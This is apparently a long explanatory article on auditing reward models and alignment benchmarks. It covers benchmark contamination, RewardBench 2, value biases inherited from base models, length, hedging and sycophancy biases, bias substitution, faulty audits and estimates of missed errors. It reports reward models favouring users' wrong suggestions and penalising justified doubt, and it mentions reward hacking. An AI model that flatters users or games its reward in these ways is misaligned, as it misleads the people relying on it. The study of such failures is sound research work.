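| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 5.8 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 5.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v2 | 4.6 | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The deletion seems to lower any model's score by about 5 points. The v0.1 model used data from September 2024, about when JudgeBench came out, so its drop probably has little to do with contamination. The best model's additional drop of about 8 points is suspicious, and it left that model behind a related one trained on less data.

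This is weak evidence because the test has only 154 questions. The best model's score fell by 21 questions and the most closely related model's fell by seven, a difference of about 9 percentage points. If every changed answer went from right to wrong, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. Wang reports only the net change, so some answers may have gone from wrong to right, which would make the standard error larger. The best model may also have learned the five-letter pattern from other data that used the same template. Wang concludes that the model was possibly, but not definitely, trained on benchmark data.

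Wang's post gives no affiliation and includes no response from Skywork. A Zhilin Wang co-wrote Nvidia's Nemotron-4 report, and Nvidia also develops reward models. If this is the same person, Wang had a professional interest in a competitor's results, though anyone with the public models could repeat the test.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

Lambert and others at the Allen Institute for AI replaced the benchmark with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). They took about 70% of the new prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, and made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models.

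By one count, seven of eight earlier reward-model tests reused existing prompts, often from the tests that developers later use to score the finished language model. This is a shared specification mistake. Benchmark builders like to show that a reward model's high score predicts a good language model, but contamination can make the two scores agree if both tests use the same prompts.

RewardBench 2 also requires the reward model to pick one right answer out of four for most items, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Much of that drop could come from the change in format. If a model has an independent 90% chance of scoring the right answer above each wrong one, it will score it above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

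Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. This is better evidence that developers had tuned their models to the first version. But the gap could arise because Malik and colleagues' models varied more in quality, which also makes scores on two tests agree more closely.

The new prompts are public, so they can leak into training data in the same way as the old ones.

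### Values that come from the base model

Reward models can also inherit faults from the language models they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, all based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they didn't have to choose which answers to test.

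The study used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and compared how reward models ranked words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring words included 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based ones.

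The developers of these ten models had used different training data, which could have caused the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest early in training and then narrowed, but it remained after 77,000 Skywork pairs. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it. In another experiment, models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. The original language models showed the same gap before any reward training, which is good evidence that it came from them.

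One-word answers are a narrow test, and the gap between Llama and Gemma was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Still, a developer who chooses a base model for its performance is also choosing some of its values, probably without knowing it.

This method reveals only differences between families, so a bias that all families share cancels out, like the shared error b in a set of studies. For example, if people would rank agency words at 100 on average, while Llama-based models rank them at 60 and Gemma-based models at 80, the comparison shows the gap of 20 but not that both families rank these words much too high. Adding Qwen or a dozen other families would not reveal the bias if they shared it, which is plausible because developers train most base models on similar text from the web.

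To find a bias of this kind, an auditor would have to ask people the same questions. Since the questions have no correct answers, the auditor would also have to decide whose answers to use as the standard.

### Tests with known answers

Auditors have a clearer standard when a reward model judges facts or arithmetic. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Three came from Skywork's second series and were trained the same way from different base models. The others were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older, much weaker model based on DeBERTa. A mistake in Skywork's training method could affect all three of its models, so for such mistakes the sample is closer to three independent models than five.

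The length test used problems from GSM8K, each with a short correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a long correct one (477). A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is short or long. The DeBERTa model did so more often when the correct solution was long, which is the familiar bias towards long answers. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, and were more likely to score the incorrect solution higher when the correct one was long.

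The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and this remedy seems to have introduced the opposite mistake of penalising length. These models would have scored perfectly on a check for whether they still favoured long answers.

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model could reasonably give a correct answer a lower score for hedging, but that answer should still score higher than a wrong one. On average, accuracy fell by 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave higher scores to the one without the hedge. If this carries over to training, a language model will lose reward for admitting doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

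The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without help. Fein and colleagues then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and counted how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
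| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. No model reached either, although the newer ones did better overall.

Comparing the five models with one another would have exposed the length bias, because its direction varied between models, but it would have been much less useful for hedging, which all five penalised. Fein and colleagues could identify these results as mistakes only because they knew which answers were right. They could not run the same tests on open-ended requests, such as advice about a quarrel with a friend, where developers most need reward models. They also tested only the reward models, so they did not measure how much of each bias a language model would learn.

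### Why a test set cannot show that a fix worked

After a developer removes a length bias from a reward model and confirms on a test set that reward no longer rises with length, training could still push the language model towards some other feature that the reward model wrongly favours. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls this bias substitution and proves that tests on a fixed set of prompts and answers cannot rule it out.

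They call the fixed set the audit distribution. The language model will write different answers after training, and the reward model's effect depends on those. In the usual theory of this kind of training,

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The result of training depends on the starting model through the "probability before training", but an audit score is calculated only from the old reward, the new reward, the true quality and the measured features of the answers in the test set. If someone changes the starting model but keeps the same test set, the result of training can change completely while every possible audit score stays the same. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the test set.

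A simplified version of their proof shows how this works. Suppose a reward model adds up three features of an answer, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

old reward = length + confidence + quality

Only quality matters to users, so length and confidence are both spurious. The developer removes length:

new reward = confidence + quality

The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. The correlation between reward and length falls from 0.58 to 0, and the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by quality rises from 70% to 75%. Both changes suggest the fix worked.

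Now suppose the developer uses the reward model to train a language model whose longer answers tend to be more hedged and slightly better. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.2 with quality, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If β is 1 and the features follow a bell curve, training raises each feature's average by the sum of its correlations with the features in the reward, including its correlation of 1 with itself.

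With the old reward, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and quality by 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. With the new reward, both rise by 1. The fix therefore makes the trained model more confident and its answers worse. The reward for length had encouraged long, hedged answers, which partly cancelled the reward for confidence.

Other starting models give other outcomes with exactly the same reward models and test set:

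| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of the fix on confidence | Effect of the fix on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The fix works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but so does the other bias |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | The bias moves to confidence |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The fix removes something useful |

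Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as substitution, even a reduction, so confidence falls in the published proof where it rises here. This definition is loose, but the theorem does not depend on it.

The theorem shows that reward models with identical audit scores can lead to different outcomes, but it does not establish how often this happens. It also assumes a test set that differs from the starting model's own answers. An auditor who uses those answers instead and knows β can estimate what training will do by giving more weight to high-reward answers. The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

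Audit scores are still useful for choosing between reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and at 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. These correlations are respectable, but too weak to establish that a particular fix did no harm.

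### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in actual training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the Skywork reward models that Fein's team had tested, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They repeated each version four times with different random seeds.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
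|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points and the model became slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes. Neither occurred when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused both. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

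Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a bias moving from length to confidence. The harm is fairly clear, but this explanation is less certain. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and about four-fifths of that growth came from more wrong answers. The same pattern could appear if the penalty simply made the answers worse and raised confidence slightly as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the trained model's reward had come to depend more on confidence, though Fein's hedging results make that plausible. The experiment covers one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%.

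They found a clearer gap between testing and use when they re-examined a published correction by Huang and colleagues. The correction estimates how reward changes with length across a whole collection of answers, then subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, averaged over five reward models. But developers who use a reward model to select answers compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model, the correction also reduced the accuracy of the selected answers on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%.

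Fein's team had proposed its own correction, which removes the direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. In the same tests on AlpacaEval, it improved the selected answers for four reward models and made them worse for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they deserve credit for publishing a result in which their own method did harm.

### Thirty fixes and a new standard

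Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported the evidence needed to show that a method had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or losing something useful. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 reported better quality after training or selection but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on quality after training or selection. None of the 30 measured confidence in the resulting answers.

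One objection is that the surveyors set the standard themselves and published it together with the survey. Earlier researchers could not have known about it, so a score of zero out of 30 was always likely. The standard also requires a list of every spurious feature that matters, which nobody has.

The argument for the standard is that training changes the answers, and it would hold even if all 30 works had relied on test sets. Part of the standard is also hardly new. Researchers who propose a better reward model could already have been expected to use it to train or select something and check the results, and 13 of the 30 works fail on that point alone.

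The zero is therefore best read as missing evidence, not as a sign that the fixes failed. The 12 works with better results are some evidence that many of the fixes helped. The finding that nobody had checked confidence is more informative, because Fein's team found that all five of its reward models penalised hedging, and a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging too.

### What to measure instead

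To show that a fix worked, a developer should use the reward model with and without the fix and compare the resulting answers. Full training is expensive, but Lamparth and colleagues also accept a short training run, or using the reward model to pick the best of several answers. They recommend using at least two starting models from different families, because the outcome can depend on the starting model.

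The comparison should cover true quality as well as length, confidence and sycophancy. A judge with the same faults as the reward model would approve the same bad answers, so quality has to be measured another way, such as with questions that have known answers. If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the bias. If a partial fix gives better answers than no fix, the original correction was too strong. If every partial fix makes the answers worse, the feature was probably useful.

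Developers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the fix. Halving every score leaves rankings unchanged, so benchmark accuracy stays the same, but it affects training the same way as doubling β. In the worked example, quality would then rise by 0.5 instead of 1.

Even a fix that passes all these checks may have moved the bias to a feature that nobody measured, such as headings and bullet points. Auditors can add such features to the list as they discover them, but they can certify a fix only for the features they have measured.

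## How to design an audit and measure what it misses

An audit is also a measurement, so its data, scoring code or defaults can be wrong. Readers are unlikely to notice, because a faulty audit can produce ordinary-looking numbers. Auditors therefore have to test their own tools and estimate how much they missed.

### An audit with faults of its own

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded what went wrong when they audited five safety benchmarks. They edited 200 questions from each and measured how the edits changed the scores of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some edits changed only the surface of a question, such as its layout or wording. Others changed its substance, for example by replacing a toxic statement with a harmless one. They summarised each result as

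ratio = average change from edits of substance / average change from edits of surface

A high ratio would suggest that the score depends on substance. A minimum denominator of 0.01 prevents division by zero.

The audit failed in five ways. First, some edits never reached the scorer. One edit relabelled the answer options, but the scoring code built its own prompt without the new labels. The edit therefore had no effect on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, or on BBQ, which tests for social bias. An earlier check missed this because it examined the prompt in a different file.

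Second, a script that searched for the chosen option found it in only 44% of Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA, and the code counted the other 56% as wrong. An edit that changed only how the model phrased its answers could therefore change its score.

Third, the scoring did not always follow the benchmark's rules. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the code treated the more stereotyped sentence as the right answer. Mistral's score of 99% meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype, but it looked like excellent fairness.

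Li and colleagues introduced another scoring fault while fixing the first. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic statements, their new code looked for the model's verdict among its 50 most likely next words. The verdict usually wasn't there, so the code fell back on the most common label. Surface edits therefore didn't change the score, and substantive edits changed it by 0.2 only because they changed the right answers. The resulting ratio of 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 looked impressive, even though the score mostly didn't depend on the model's output. They found the bug only by looking at the raw probabilities.

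Fourth, they calculated some error bars as if the edited questions were independent of the originals. Fifth, the ratio did not suit every benchmark. BBQ's edits swap one social group for another, and a fair model should give the same answer to both versions, so a ratio of zero could mean either that the model is fair or that the test is useless.

They responded with six checks:

| Check | In place? |
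|---|---|
| Fewer than 20% of edits leave the scored prompt unchanged, and any script can read at least 95% of answers | Partly |
| The score before editing beats guessing by at least two standard errors | Yes |
| Surface edits change the score by at least 0.02, so that a tiny number does not inflate the ratio | Yes |
| Error bars keep each edited question with its original | Yes |
| Auditors state whether a good model's answers should change | Proposed |
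| After every repair, auditors inspect the raw output and add a test for the bug | Proposed |

A result counted as "confirmatory" only if all six checks were in place and it passed them. Two of the checks had only been proposed, so none of the ten results (five benchmarks, two models) could have qualified. Three results were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check, and two were "exploratory". Li and colleagues state that the lack of confirmatory results is a consequence of their procedure, not evidence against the benchmarks.

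Even the two exploratory results, both on TruthfulQA, look doubtful. The average change from substantive edits was exactly 1.000 for both models, so every question must have switched between right and wrong under every such edit, even though the models initially got only about half of them right. This could happen if the models kept their answers while the answer key reversed. Li and colleagues warn that an undetected scoring fault can produce a high ratio, but none of their six checks tests for a suspiciously large change.

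The repairs changed the verdict on seven of the ten results. Li and colleagues ask other auditors to publish a log of every fault, including what readers would have seen in the numbers and how much the repair changed them. Their audit is a single small case, but well-run projects have similar problems. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed results from HAL, a respected public leaderboard for AI agents. On tasks from an airline customer-service test, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. But the grader had run on only 51% of the general agent's conversations, and the rest were counted as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations, the gap disappeared. Readers could have spotted the problem if the leaderboard had reported the share of conversations graded.

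### The chance of finding a mistake

Suppose a share p of the works in a field contain a certain mistake, and coders notice it in a share s of the affected works they read (the sensitivity). If the coders read n works chosen at random, the chance that they notice it at least once is

1 − (1 − ps)^n

For p = 0.05, s = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 0.92.

Shared mistakes are easier to find in one respect, because so many works contain them. If 90% of works have the mistake and coders notice it only one time in ten, reading 30 works gives a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But if the checklist has no item for the mistake and coders only answer the checklist, they have no chance of finding it, however many works they read.

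The formula also assumes that coders' misses are independent. Suppose instead that the whole team has a 50% chance of understanding an item, and so notices the mistake either in every affected work or in none. Average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the chance of finding the mistake at least once in 100 works falls from 92% to about 50%.

### Correcting the count

If auditors flag 30% of works, the true share with the fault may be quite different, because they will have missed some faulty works and flagged some sound ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. It uses the share flagged (q), the sensitivity (Se) and the specificity (Sp), which is the share of sound works that the auditors correctly pass:

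true share = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If auditors flag 30% of works (q = 0.3), catch 80% of faulty works (Se = 0.8) and correctly pass 90% of sound ones (Sp = 0.9), the true share of faulty works is 0.2 / 0.7, or 28.6%. In a field of 1,000 works, 286 would be faulty, and the auditors would flag 229 of them. They would also flag 71 of the 714 sound works, for a total of 300. The missed faults and false flags nearly cancel out here, but only by luck. If specificity were 0.75, the same 30% would mean that 9% of works were faulty. If it were 0.70, the auditors would flag 30% of works even in a field with no faults.

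Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used this correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper make the same criticism. With 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, they used GPT-5.4 as the judge and measured its errors on 164 pairs that people had labelled. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. For two human reviewers, the corrected overlap was about 3%. These figures imply an uncorrected overlap of about 6%, so slightly more than half of the judge's apparent matches would have been false.

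The correction cannot help with a fault that the auditors never notice. If Se is 0 and Sp is 1, the auditors flag nothing and the formula gives 0 / 0.

### Two auditors

Auditors can also estimate how many faults they missed by working separately and comparing what they found. Suppose Anna finds 40 faults in a set of benchmarks and Ben finds 30, with 20 in common. Anna found 20 of Ben's 30, so she seems to catch about two-thirds of all faults. If her 40 are two-thirds of the total, the total is 60:

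total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different faults, so about ten remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is too low if Anna and Ben have the same blind spots. Suppose there are 100 faults, but 40 of them are habits that both auditors consider normal. Anna finds two-thirds of the other 60 and Ben finds half, independently of each other. They would again find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, and again estimate 60, so their results would not reveal the missing 40.

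A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, can be adapted to show how strong this effect is. If Anna finds a share a of all faults, Ben finds a share b, and r is the correlation between their hits, then

share found by both = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

For 100 faults, a = 0.4 and b = 0.3:

| Correlation r | Faults found by both | Estimated total |
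|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 84 |
| 0.26 | 18 | 67 |
| 0.36 | 20 | 60 |

The last two correlations come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues in which pairs of language models judged whether statements were true. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those values, switching to auditors from different families would raise the estimate only from 60 to 67.

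The estimate can also be too high. If Anna reads only the papers and Ben reads only the code, they will find few of the same faults, even if together they miss very little. Two auditors who use this formula should therefore have access to the same material, and they should confirm their flags before counting them.

### Planted faults

Auditors can plant faults in papers and count how many they catch, just as Oren's team contaminated a model on purpose to test their method. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the altered papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was too easy to catch, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting information, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

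The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. If the 11 systems in the main results had missed errors independently, at their individual rates, there would have been less than a 2% chance of any error being missed by all 11. Seven were, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. This is a problem for specification audits, because a missing definition or justification is also a deletion.

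Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. A language model also did the matching, with only some checking by hand.

Results should be broken down by type of fault, because an average can hide a serious weakness. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 35.4% of planted experimental errors but only 10.0% of errors in reasoning. Planting more faults makes the estimate of sensitivity more precise. If auditors catch 14 of 20, the 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from about 48% to 86%, but if they catch 70 of 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%.

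Language models can plant the errors, as they did for the 713 pairs of papers and errors in *FLAWS* (2025), but a mistake has to be recognised before it can be planted. Litvak also considered using the results to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If systems catch 10% of a type, one could multiply the number found by ten. Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, this method fails for errors that no system catches.

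### Language models as auditors of papers

Language models have made it affordable to read every paper in a field. AAAI, a large AI conference, used them to review all the main submissions for its 2026 meeting, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) puts the cost at less than $1 per paper.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers examined 316 of the flags and judged 263 to be real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also caught 60.0% of 90 mistakes that they had planted in papers of their own. These figures give a rough corrected estimate:

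4.66 × 0.832 / 0.600 = 6.5 mistakes per paper

This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to catch as planted ones. It also assumes that precision is the same for all papers, but the 316 flags came only from papers with at least one potentially serious flag.

Most of the mistakes were minor, and over half were in mathematics or formulas. Bianchi and colleagues told the checker not to comment on experimental design, so it could flag a table that contradicted the text but not a specification mistake such as a benchmark that measured the wrong thing.

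Newer systems catch more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on 29 real errors in proofs and equations that had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.2% of them. The full system, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computing time on the harder ones, caught 89.7%. Real errors make a better test than planted ones, though the model's training data may have included reports of some of these retractions. Precision is less impressive. Among surveyed authors who tried earlier versions at two conferences, only 56% and 65% called the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

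Some models flag nearly every article. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every published article it read, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of articles in six journals. The number of errors reported depended much more on the model than on the journal. An auditor who used either model without measuring its specificity would learn almost nothing about the articles.

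Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers on questions of design as well as correctness. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

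The models' incorrect criticisms often came from limited knowledge of a subfield's methods. That is a weakness in ordinary peer review, but it could help in an audit for shared mistakes, because an outsider may question a habit that insiders take for granted. The raters came from the same subfields as the papers, so they may have marked some valid criticisms of shared habits as incorrect.

### How far models share their errors

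In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. One AI reviewer covered 27% of the human reviewers' criticisms. Three covered 46%, less than the 61% they would have covered if they were independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would cause part of this overlap. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies, so better auditors may also make more similar mistakes.

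Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the effective number of independent judges was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these pairs may be ambiguous.

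Shared conventions can also mislead every model at once. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave unanimous answers that were marked wrong on six of 198 hard science questions. Two of the six were not real errors. The other four each came from a shared convention or shortcut, such as giving an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

As with studies that share a bias, auditors need an outside reference or further assumptions to find an error that every model makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows this for panels of AI judges. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), which deals with company filings, points out that a rule in the surrounding software can also impose the same error on every model. For example, the program that converted PDFs to text for Bianchi and colleagues once dropped a square root sign,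 and the checker flagged a correct formula as wrong. Five different models reading the same text could all have made that mistake.

People often recommend an auditor from a different model family. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this by adding misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that experts recommend the wrong answer. With that cue, Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time on its own. When GPT-4o reviewed its reasoning and gave the final answer, accuracy rose to 82.8%. A chain of two Qwen models reached 74.0%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that an auditor from the same family recovers only part of the loss.

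The comparison isn't fair, because the first answer in the all-Qwen chain came from a much smaller model, and GPT-4o was already better than Qwen at resisting this cue. Across all four kinds of cue, the all-Qwen chain averaged 80.7%, GPT-4o as auditor averaged 82.4%, and the other four outside auditors averaged between 60.5% and 77.8%. Three of those four did worse on average than Qwen with no auditor. Kimi-K2.5 did worst, even though it was the best model at resisting three of the four cues on its own.

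Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing model families. Mixing reduced the correlation between errors, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Auditors would do better to choose models by testing them on planted faults, in the role they will have in the audit.

### A plan for one audit

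The following plan is for an audit of alignment benchmarks and reward models. The numbers are only suggestions.

1. Draw the sample. List the alignment benchmarks and reward models released in the past three years, including those that companies published only on their own websites. Choose 150 benchmarks and 50 reward models at random, and audit the most widely used ones separately. If a listed mistake affects 5% of works and coders catch half the cases, there is a 98% chance of finding it among the benchmarks and a 72% chance among the reward models. Record each work's base model, data sources and scoring software, so that a fault in a shared component leads to everything that uses it.

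2. Get checklist items from outside the field. Ask specialists in educational testing, medical statistics and safety engineering how a score like this could mislead. Keep an item only if the argument for it would still hold if every benchmark did the opposite. One item might be whether a program that refuses every request gets a high safety score. Another might be whether a reward model gives a correct answer a lower score than a wrong one when the correct answer admits some doubt. For reward models, include some short training runs or best-of-several selections, because a fixed test set cannot show what training will do. Publish the list and the rules for answering it before coding begins.

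3. Plant faults. Have people who will not do any coding put about 100 faults into copies of 20 works, and make half of them deletions. Most should be specification mistakes, such as a claim about honesty attached to a test of medical knowledge. For reward models, train a few small ones on data with a known bias. To measure specificity, have experts agree in advance on 50 works that are sound on a given item. If the auditors flag none of the 50, specificity is probably at least 94%. Run the whole pipeline on these works first, inspect the raw output, and keep a log of every repair.

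4. Use auditors who differ from one another. One team could consist of people from outside AI, and another could use two or three language models that did well on different types of planted fault. Give both teams the same papers, code and data, but do not let them share the software that reads the files. The models should also judge each claim and its opposite in separate requests, for example that a score supports the authors' conclusion and that it does not. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues use this trick to set a minimum for shared errors, though it misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

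5. Ask an open question. Before auditors see the checklist, have them write down what would have to be true for the score to support the authors' claim, and which of those things the authors have not shown. This gives unlisted mistakes some chance of being noticed. If 90% of 200 works share a mistake and auditors mention it in only 2% of affected works, there is a 97% chance that it will come up at least once. The remark could easily get lost among hundreds of others, so someone from outside the field should read them all. If a criticism seems sound, add it to the checklist and go back through the whole sample.

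6. Send the flags to the authors. Give them six weeks to reply, and publish their replies next to the flags. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors that Liu reported and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks, although they left the archived numbers as they were. Maintainers of another benchmark had not replied after two months. Authors can correct misunderstandings, but they should not have a veto, because they may share the habit in question. Then report the share flagged, the corrected share and the two-team estimate of missed faults, and state that the estimate will be too low if the teams have the same blind spots.

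7. Repeat the audit after two years on a new sample. The auditors will have changed as well as the field, especially if they are language models. Suppose 20% of works have a fault both times and there are no false alarms. If sensitivity rises from 60% to 90%, the share flagged will rise from 12% to 18%, and the field will seem to be getting worse. To prevent this, run the new auditors on the old planted faults and on part of the first sample. Check the rerun itself too. When Liu rescored old files from a benchmark called τ²-bench with newer software, four scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the program had misread the type of file, and it gave no error message.
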